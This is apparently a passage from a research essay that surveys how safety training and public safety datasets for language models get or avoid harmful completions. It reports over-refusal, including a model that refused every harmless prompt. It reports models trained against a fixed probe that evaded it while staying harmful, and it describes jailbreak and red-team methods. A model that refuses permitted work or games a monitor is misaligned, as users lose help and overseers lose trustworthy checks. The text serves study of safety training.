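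On the face of it, this does away with harmful completions. The rules are in plain English, and during RL the grader scores whatever the model happens to write. But the weights have to come from somewhere. Mu and colleagues fitted them to synthetic data, with four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that the model should refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals, and one response with the forbidden content. A helpful-only model wrote them all. The fitting minimises

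$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_a,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{tot}(p,c_b) - R_{tot}(p,c_a)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons and $c_a$ is the better response in each. A comparison adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1.

This is preference learning again, on a much smaller scale. This reward model has a couple of dozen weights to set, compared with the vast number in a typical one, so it needs far less data. About 300 prompts per category were enough to reduce the error rate. Mu and colleagues also describe setting the weights by hand, which would remove the need for written harmful answers in this step.

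The helpful-only model was also the grader, because it labelled forbidden content more precisely. The researchers tuned its instructions against 518 responses they had labelled themselves. So this method uses a non-refusing model for both writing and grading, even though the RL stage appears free of harmful data.

The table below compares three large models. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human ratings of safety data, and one used the rules. The first column covers 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, and the other two come from a separate human evaluation.

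| Training | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 99.8% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the last two columns into an F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either number is low, and report 97.1 for the rules against 91.7 for human ratings. The model trained with human ratings was safer but far too cautious. An earlier run refused every harmless prompt in the test, which the researchers traced to a shortage of needless refusals with low ratings in the training data. As with LLaMA, a model that refused too much lacked examples of bad refusals or harmless requests.

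One of their ablations, on a smaller model, bears directly on premise 2. They kept the SFT on ideal responses but removed the rule-based score, which could penalize bad responses, from RL. The resulting model was moderately safer than one trained only for helpfulness, but less safe than one trained with the full method. The ablation doesn't fully isolate the effect of SFT, because RL for helpfulness alone may have undone some of what SFT had taught.

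### Giving the model the policy to read

A scorer that can read the policy doesn't have to learn it from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method based on this idea for o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Developers start with a model trained for helpfulness with no safety data. They give it a safety-related prompt together with the relevant part of the written policy, and it reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they train the model with RL, using the same judge to score new responses.

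No person writes or labels harmful answers for this method. The model in training produces all the harmful completions, either as unsafe drafts that the filter discards or as responses that RL penalises. That model starts out helpful-only, so the four-step argument is half right here, because the method does begin with a model that doesn't refuse, but uses it as the student. Every developer has such a model before safety training begins, so there is no need to find or build another. The model also produces fewer harmful completions early on, since it learns to refuse in SFT, before RL starts.

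OpenAI found o1 better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Improving one of these abilities often worsens the other. But these are four different models, and o1's greater reasoning ability could account for some of the difference.

Researchers outside OpenAI have built small versions of OpenAI's method. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, attached them to 41,000 instructions, and gave the combined prompts to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The final training set has only about 1,000 examples. A later paper, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the underlying base model. If that is correct, training a model to reason about a policy may not remove unsafe behaviour that the base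 model already had.

### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept this first stage, with some changes, and replaced the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording hinted at bad intent. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the request, which users could easily disguise.

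The new reward judges only the response:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ is a safety score between 0 and 1, where 0 means a severe or definite violation of the policy and minor violations get values in between. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, measures how well a response does what the user asked or helps in another way, by explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative.

Some invented scores for the burglary request show the effect:

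| Response | $s$ | $h$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [harmful answer] | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General remarks that stray slightly over the line | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Refusal that suggests phoning the neighbour | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A scorer that checked only for refusal would rate the second and fourth responses equally. With this reward, eight refusals to one prompt can still earn different scores, but the model learns only to be more helpful from those differences. Safety training still depends on the model producing some harmful text.

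The model may keep producing harmful answers for longer than it would under refusal training. Extra detail raises the helpfulness score $h$ until the safety score $s$ begins to fall, which pushes the model to stay near the limit of what is safe and sometimes cross it. This follows from the formula, but Yuan and colleagues don't report measuring it.

They compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, drawing four responses to each. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts (those with both innocent and harmful uses) and by 10 on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in design, data and general ability. When they compared two models that differed only in safety training, the new method was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe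 on malicious requests about illicit activity. So much of the 10-point gain on malicious prompts probably comes from the other differences between GPT-5 and o3.

The gains in helpfulness are clearer, though the 1-to-4 scale favours the new method because it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark. In the controlled pair of models, the new method's safe responses to malicious prompts scored over a point higher. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

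The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. A reward that penalizes worse violations more heavily should have this effect, and the controlled pair showed the same trend.

The production comparison provides limited evidence on premise 2. OpenAI had trained o3 with deliberative alignment, so neither method relied on a stock of written harmful answers. The results show that a better reward improves this kind of training, but not whether adding such answers would have improved it further.

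### Working on the model's internals

The methods described so far train a model on text or on scores for text. Others work on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token it reads or writes. Researchers can look for a pattern in those numbers that accompanies harm or refusal, then act on that pattern.

Rank-one safety injection, which Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced, uses only prompts. It builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The researchers fed each model 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its activations, typically at the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones gives the direction. They scaled it to length 1, wrote it as $\hat{s}$, and added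 it to the weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{T}$$

$W$ is any matrix that writes into the model's main stream of activations, $\bar{w}$ is the average of its rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For an input $x$, the new matrix gives the old output plus $\alpha(\bar{w}\cdot x)\,\hat{s}$, where $\bar{w}\cdot x$ is the average entry of the old output. The edit therefore pushes the output along the refusal direction $\hat{s}$ in proportion to that average, and it takes no training steps.

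The models that had refused the fewest harmful prompts improved the most. Yi-6B-Chat went from refusing 81.3% of them to 99.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already at 98.2%, reached 99.1%. Jailbreaks also became less effective, with the success rate of one set against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falling from 90.7% to 36.7%. But the training also made the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, comply with fewer harmless requests, down from 98.6% to 91.4%.

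All of those models had already learned to refuse, possibly with the help of harmful completions, and the edit amplified that tendency. A harder test used Dolphin models, which are uncensored. Applying the method directly to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version reduced refusals from 50.0% to 33.6%. The researchers then put an instruction to reject harmful requests in front of the prompts while they measured the direction, and removed it afterwards. With this change, refusals rose to 86.0%.

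This resembles a small-scale version of deliberative alignment. In both, a written instruction makes the model behave well temporarily, and the developers then make the behaviour permanent and remove the instruction. Nobody has to supply a harmful answer, as long as the model can already follow the instruction. But the protection was fairly weak. The same set of jailbreaks still worked on the edited Dolphin model 70.4% of the time, and Abu Shairah and colleagues recommend the method only as a supplement to other defences.

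*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) works on activations during the response, and its need for data is quite different. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. In its simplest form it computes $z(h) = w\cdot h + b$ for the activations $h$ at one token, and a positive $z$ means harmful. The researchers fitted their probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions from BeaverTails. They then had the model write its own responses and trained it to bring the probe's score down:

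$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\;1+z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the responses. The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The second term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless tasks.

Their two models were a Llama 3 with its refusals removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. Both models learned to evade a fixed probe. Its loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead refitted the probe after every update, using the same 1,500 completions but the changed model's activations, harmfulness fell substantially. So this method uses its written harmful answers throughout training.

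The models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" can be a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The models had been trained on what to avoid but never shown a good response. Bianchi and colleagues' experiment was nearly the reverse. Its training data contained refusals and no harmful answers, and the models learned to refuse, sometimes far too readily.

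The probe-trained models withstood some attacks well. When an attacker supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, they resisted much better than models trained with DPO on 750 pairs. Against machine-optimised text added to the prompt, DPO did best on Llama and the probes did best on Mistral. On ordinary requests, DPO needed about 5,000 pairs to match the probes' balance of safety and usefulness. The standard technique for removing refusals changed the probe-trained models' harmfulness by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama 3 assistant's from 0.09 to 0.76. However, none of these attacks took the probes into account, and earlier work has shown that attackers who do so can defeat defences of this type.

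The two methods need different data because rank-one injection finds its direction in prompts, while a probe has to detect harm in responses. Input and output classifiers need different data for the same reason.

### Removing the dangerous material

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to let anyone download the model's weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the RL environments.

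*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The released version left twice as many tasks unsolved, but it was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The gain from general improvement was several times larger than the loss from the cuts.

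The approach is attractive for an open model because users can strip out refusals but can't as easily restore knowledge the model never had. However, it doesn't teach the model to refuse. A model that knows less about hacking will still try to help an attacker, only less well. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot's figures measure success at hacking tasks and don't include a refusal rate for K3.1 Pro.

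### Which methods need which text

Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about refusal training in general. A few hundred prompts with good responses can teach a small model to decline plainly harmful requests. The premise has more force when training goes on to correct the model's own mistakes, because something then has to recognise a harmful answer. Rule-based rewards and probes got that ability partly from written harmful completions. Deliberative alignment and safe-completions get it from a capable judge with a written policy, and the model in training produces the harmful text. None of these experiments addresses whether such a judge could exist without harmful answers in its own training.

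| Method | Harmful text that training needs | Where else harmful text comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Data removal | None | Developers must find the dangerous material to remove it |
| SFT on refusals | Prompts only | The grader in the LLaMA tests learned from rated harmful conversations |
| Rank-one safety injection | Prompts only | Earlier training may have used harmful completions to create the refusals it amplifies |
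| Deliberative alignment | Prompts, then the model's own samples | A judge discards unsafe drafts before SFT |
| Safe-completions | Prompts, then the model's own samples | A judge grades how severe each violation is |
| Rule-based rewards | Written completions to fit the weights, then the model's own samples | Researchers tuned the grader on responses they had labelled by hand |
| Training against probes | Written completions to fit and refit the probes, plus the model's own samples | A judge model scores responses in testing |

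## What the public safety datasets contain and who wrote the harmful answers

Researchers can often download the written harmful completions they need. The completions in the probe experiments came from BeaverTails, and Bianchi and colleagues trained their grader on conversations that Anthropic had released. Models wrote the harmful answers in the best-known public datasets, and most of those models had little or no refusal training. This is consistent with the claim that developers need models that don't refuse, but it is weak evidence, because such models were easy to find when researchers built these datasets. A researcher could have used one without ever encountering a refusal.

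### Anthropic's crowdworkers and the models they attacked

Anthropic hired people to chat with its models and provoke harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 of these attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After each conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Reviewers later tagged each of 1,000 sampled conversations with up to two of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common.

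Models wrote all the answers to the workers' attacks. Nearly half the attacks (17,739) targeted one model with 52 billion parameters, whose only safety measure was a set of 14 sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Workers could often get harmful answers from models like this just by asking. Across all the models, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as highly successful. They got two responses at every turn, which gave them twice as many chances to get a harmful one.

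Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the workers' choices to train preference models, also called reward models. Their harmlessness data has about 44,000 comparisons. Of these, 42,000, or about 95%, came from the model prepared with sample conversations, which had almost no training in harmlessness. The other 2,000 came from versions that filtered their own responses. Later models, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contributed 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness and none on harmlessness.

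Ganguli and colleagues also measured how well different kinds of training resisted the workers. They tested four types of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model, shown one sample conversation so that it would act as an assistant
- the same model with the 14 well-behaved sample conversations
- a model that wrote 16 responses and showed the worker the two that a preference model rated least harmful (rejection sampling)
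- a model trained with RLHF

The 14 sample conversations made no discernible difference to the workers' ratings compared with the plain model. The workers rated rejection sampling the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues suspect this was because its responses tended to be evasive. The researchers also used the preference model to score each conversation by its most harmful response. On that measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest matched rejection sampling. The other three types showed no such trend. But the researchers had also used the preference model to train the RLHF models, so a good score from it partly shows that the training worked as designed. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size, which is a reason for caution.

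The comparisons are flawed as training data because they record only which of two responses a worker found more harmful. Both may be harmful, or neither. Each conversation then continued from the more harmful response, so the dialogues got steadily worse and contain few examples of good behaviour. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers pick the better response instead. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons, which covered helpfulness as well.

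Later projects, including Bianchi and colleagues' experiment, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, have mostly reused the workers' prompts and dropped the models' answers. Anthropic reused the comparisons in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which measured its own method against models trained on human feedback.

### BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, was the first dataset to add new harmful answers to Anthropic's prompts on a large scale. It uses the opening question from each of Anthropic's conversations, along with some prompts from another source. For the first release, Alpaca-7B answered each prompt several times. Alpaca is a LLaMA model that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. It needed no jailbreak to answer, and on 140 red-team prompts it was clearly less safe than GPT-3.5-turbo.

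The larger release contains 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, built on 16,851 prompts. It is often described as having 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts annotations, which average 3.34 per pair. Crowdworkers checked each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as theft, drug abuse and self-harm, and marked it unsafe if any applied. About 55% of the annotations are "unsafe", which suggests roughly 55,000 distinct harmful answers.

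These answers are below expert quality. In the first release they average 61 words, and some are garbled because the researchers set Alpaca to sample very randomly. A garbled answer is a poor example of compliance, though clumsiness alone may not matter much in a rejected response.

The workers also ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From these rankings Ji and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. The cost model's loss has two parts:

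$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful of two responses to prompt $x$, and $y_s$ is the safer one. The sign $s(y)$ is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for a safe one. The first part is the usual reward-model loss, which doesn't determine where zero falls on the scale. The second part sets the zero point, so that unsafe responses should score above 0 and safe ones below.

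Suppose both responses to the burglary request are harmful, one more than the other. Scores of 5 and 3 satisfy the comparison, but so do −3 and −5. The second part of the loss penalizes the negative scores, adding 3.05 for a harmful response at −3 and only 0.05 for one at +3. A pair of harmful answers then still teaches the model that both are bad, which Anthropic's comparisons could not do. On test data, the cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero, but picked the more harmful of two responses only 74.4% of the time. Annotators also found ranking harder, agreeing on 82% of the safety labels and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons.

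To train a language model with both scores, Ji and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-R(x,y) + \lambda\, C(x,y)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above zero, making harm more expensive, and falls again once the average drops below zero. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained Alpaca to the original 82.6% of the time for harmlessness and 85.6% for helpfulness. A version trained on a single ranking that mixed the two qualities reached 68.6% and 65.1%, but it also used a different training method, so the separate labels may not deserve all the credit.

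Other researchers have used BeaverTails to test new ways of training on preferences. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), for example, used a subset of 10,000 examples to adapt DPO to several goals at once, and also reused the reward and cost models.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and its two preferences

Much of the same team built a successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), for which models also wrote prompts. It contains 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is something a person recovers from without help, moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, and severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. Twenty-eight annotators assigned the labels with the help of AI.

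A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 general instructions, wrote 63.6% of the prompts. An uncensored model, WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, wrote another 14.0% of the prompts but none of the answers. Three smaller models, also trained on Alpaca's instructions, wrote those.

The researchers gave two reasons for not using ready-made chat models to write the answers, and neither involved refusals. They wanted the fine-tuning data to be public, so that others could trace how each stage changed the model, and they wanted models small enough for an academic lab to train. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore shows that models without refusal training are good at supplying harmful answers, but not that its creators had tried aligned models and failed.

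As in BeaverTails, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two can point in opposite directions. A schematic pair for the burglary request would look like this:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | [harmful answer] | A short refusal |
| Safety label | Unsafe, moderate | Safe |
| More helpful | Yes | No |
| Less harmful | No | Yes |

"Helpful" here means only that the response does what the user asked. Someone giving a single verdict would have to weigh help against harm, and two people might weigh them differently. With separate labels, developers can make that choice later. Ko and colleagues drew their benchmark for helpful-only models from 196 pairs in which the two labels conflict. Separate labels also make misuse simple, since training on the helpfulness labels alone would teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

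Ji and colleagues used the data to train a classifier that sorted PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs into safe and unsafe with 93% accuracy. They also trained the small Alpaca models with RLHF. The model based on Llama 2 beat its original version on harmlessness 94.0% of the time when trained on separate preferences and 88.6% when trained on single ones. For the oldest model, separate preferences had an advantage of only 0.4 points. Here too, the training method changed along with the labels.

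### WildJailbreak and the datasets that followed

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and responses. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful prompts in 13 categories, and GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed refusal for each. GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B then disguised the plain prompts as jailbreaks, and the researchers paired each disguised prompt with the refusal to its plain version. The other half of the dataset contains helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones or jailbreaks.

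The training examples are not supposed to contain any harmful answers. Two aligned models wrote the harmful requests and their refusals, which shows that aligned models can do much of the work of writing prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 general examples plus different sets of safety data. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. The last column gives the percentage of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the model refused.

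| Safety data added | HarmBench requests | Held-out WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public datasets | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

The result for the held-out attacks overstates WildJailbreak's benefit, because the same process produced both the attacks and the training prompts. HarmBench, an independent benchmark, is a fairer test, and the improvement there is nearly as large. The model in the last row, trained without the harmless lookalikes, refuses far too much, as Bianchi and colleagues' model did.

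The older datasets in the second row, which included Anthropic's comparisons and data from the Peking University project, did worse on HarmBench than no safety data. The likely reason, according to *WildTeaming at Scale*, is that the researchers had trained the model to imitate preferred responses, which may only be the better of two bad ones. The fault is more in how they used the data than in the data itself, since RLHF on BeaverTails did make Alpaca safer.

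Older attacks were also simpler, since the workers who wrote them in 2022 had little reason to use elaborate tactics. In samples of 500 prompts, GPT-4 found an average of 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt in Anthropic's data, compared with more than six in attacks from real users. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only the user attacks that got past a lightly trained model.

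The same institute soon needed harmful answers after all, because Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, were building a classifier that judges responses as well as prompts. Their dataset, WildGuardMix, has 92,000 labelled examples. They sent each synthetic prompt to a group of eight models, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. Five were ordinary chat models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three were uncensored Dolphin models. GPT-4 then checked whether each response had followed the instruction and reclassified those that hadn't. When an aligned model refused despite being told to comply, its response could still serve as a refusal, and a Dolphin model could supply the compliant answer.

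Rao and colleagues took 10,551 harmful prompts from this pool for training, each with both a refusal and a compliant response. People who checked 500 of GPT-4's labels agreed with 95% of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for harmful responses. The finished classifier cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4% when placed in front of a chat model. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix share a method for writing prompts and the same 13 categories of harm, but only WildGuardMix needed harmful answers, because it was built for judging responses.

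More recent projects, including those of NVIDIA and of Neuwinger and colleagues, have often produced their own harmful answers. For *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues wrote 509 harmful programming requests by hand, on subjects such as malware and copyright, and collected responses from 70 existing models. People labelled a sample of the responses on a four-step scale from refusal to full compliance, and the researchers trained a small classifier to label the rest. They did this to test the models, but the method also yields harmful completions whenever a model complies.

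Recent papers still cite the older datasets. *Suan* (2026), a paper on preference training for safety, cites BeaverTails, and *PoEM* (2026), on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, cites PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows who or what wrote each part of the main datasets.

| Dataset | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's own models, mostly one with little safety training | The same crowdworkers |
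| BeaverTails | Mostly Anthropic's crowdworkers | Alpaca-7B (first release) | About 70 crowdworkers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mostly models, one of them uncensored | Three small models trained on Alpaca's data | 28 annotators with AI help |
| WildJailbreak | GPT-4 and Mixtral | None | Set by how each example was made |
| WildGuardMix | Models, real users and crowdworkers | Chat models and uncensored models, told to comply | GPT-4, with human checks |
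| *Code Red!* | Researchers | 70 existing models | A classifier trained on human labels |

### Collecting harmful text instead of generating it

A developer could avoid asking any model for harmful answers by finding text that already exists or paying people to write it.

The WildJailbreak team searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large public collections of real conversations with language models. They kept a prompt if a moderation system had flagged its conversation and a lightly trained model gave it a harmful answer. This left about 16,850 prompts, in which GPT-4 identified some 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics, far more than in any other source the team examined.

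The answers in such logs are less useful. WildChat's come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained to refuse, so the answer to a harmful request will often be a refusal. Any harmful answers may well be the result of jailbreaks. Logs also cover only the topics that users happened to raise. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix took only the users' messages from these conversations.

Web text contains plenty of harmful material that no model had to write, and it can teach a model bad behaviour. Ganguli and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher trained in 2022 on posts from a notoriously racist message board. But a web page isn't a response to a request, so to make a preference pair from a forum post about locks, someone would have to write both a request that it answers and a refusal. The post would also differ from an assistant's refusal in tone, layout and length,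 the kind of surface cues that Wang and colleagues warn about. Web text seems better suited to training a classifier to recognise dangerous material than to serving as the rejected response in a preference pair.

Human writers can produce a harmful answer to any request, in any style and in the format of an assistant's response. Replacing the roughly 55,000 harmful answers in BeaverTails, at 61 words each, would mean writing about 3.4 million words. If writers managed 500 words an hour and earned $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid some of its workers, this would take about 6,800 hours and cost $136,000. A large company could afford that, though a university group might not be able to. Anthropic had spent at least $60,000 on its crowdworkers alone. Reading harmful text can also distress people, although in Ganguli and colleagues' survey of reviewers, who could skip conversations, "upset"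 averaged only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4.

It's less clear that human-written answers would work as well in training. Bai and colleagues describe an example where Anthropic's researchers wrote two responses to a question about American elections, one admitting ignorance and the other fluent but subtly wrong. The preference models strongly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suggest this was because the models had learned only from machine-written responses. The wrong answer was inaccurate, not dangerous, so the example is only suggestive. It could support adding human-written text to cover cases that models don't produce, or it could mean that what a model learns from human text may not carry over to its own mistakes.

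Harmful answers on the most dangerous subjects would also need writers with rare knowledge. Anthropic's workers asked about bombs and methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure the workers could tell whether the answers were any good. A crowdworker could write something that looks like compliance, which may be enough for a preference pair, but training a classifier to separate a working recipe from a useless one would require a chemist.

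## How far aligned models decline to write, attack or judge

The public datasets are only weak evidence for premise 3, that aligned models rarely write harmful completions. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask aligned models to write harmful answers, attack another model or judge responses. The results differ considerably between these tasks.

### Writing harmful answers

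Chae and colleagues tested three small models, whose average rates of harmful answers to plain harmful requests ranged from 2.15% to 26.76%. These averages are approximate, since the paper's detailed results average closer to 1.1% for Llama, 4.6% for Qwen and 31% for Mistral.

A developer who wants $N$ harmful answers from a model that gives one with probability $p$ needs about $N/p$ attempts. With a small model, the attempts are cheap. Llama would need about 233,000 of them to produce 5,000 harmful answers, which would cost about $14 at 300 tokens per response and 20 cents per million tokens.

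Sorting the responses is harder, because something has to find the few harmful answers among all the refusals. Suppose a judge model catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags only 1% of the other responses. The share of flagged responses that really are harmful is then

$$\frac{p}{p + 0.01\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to the reported rates, plus an invented rate of 0.1% for a model with more thorough refusal training.

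| Harmful share of responses | Attempts needed for 5,000 harmful answers | Harmless responses flagged by mistake | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.76% (Mistral) | 18,700 | 140 | 97% |
| 4.69% (Qwen) | 107,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 2.15% (Llama) | 233,000 | 2,300 | 69% |
| 0.1% (invented) | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 9% |

In the last row, about ten of every eleven flagged responses are false alarms, and most of those would be refusals. Using them as rejected answers would create pairs in which both answers are refusals, the kind of data that made Gemma and Llama refuse less often in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Checking all 55,000 flagged responses by hand would take over 900 hours at a minute each. Generation is no longer cheap either, since five million attempts would cost $22,500 at $15 per million tokens, a plausible price for a large commercial model. The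 company selling access might well close the account before the attempts were finished.

Recent large models are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests and refused fewer benign requests than almost any other recent model. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

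Some refusals now happen outside the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers around it. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. They also screen for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. People who build safety datasets are likely to be in the remaining few per cent, since they ask about dangerous subjects and collect responses in bulk. Even a usable answer from Opus 4.8 comes from a different model, which matters for anyone who wants both halves of a preference pair to share a style.

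### Attacking another model

Developers once relied on people to write attacks, but *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker model could write many of them. The attacker writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the bad answers. Both the attacker and the target were Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but the target also had a written introduction that made it act as a chatbot.

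The simplest version hardly needed an attacker willing to do harm. The researchers had Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone and collected half a million different ones. The classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies offensive, or 3.7%. Only 2.3% of the questions themselves were offensive, so an aligned model could probably have written nearly all of them. The offensive replies were a by-product that a developer could use as the rejected responses in preference pairs.

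Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it relied on one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. A penalty for departing too far from the original model's way of writing made the questions more varied but somewhat less successful. Training the target on the repetitive questions would mostly have taught it to handle one topic.

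The attacker, Gopher, had no refusal training, so researchers didn't have to worry that it would decline. Later methods usually tell the attacker explicitly which harmful answer to obtain. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports, citing two earlier studies, that aligned models typically refuse this work. Researchers had therefore mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. Panfilov and colleagues instead removed the refusals from 22 open models. They found that attacks succeed far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

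If the strongest models won't write attacks, weaker models will write the prompts for red-team corpora, the collections of attacks that developers use in training and testing. A strong new model may already resist most of these prompts. In that case, a good score is poor evidence that the model would withstand a better attacker. The corpus is also less useful for training, because prompts that the model refuses yield no harmful completions, and it loses value as the models it is used on improve.

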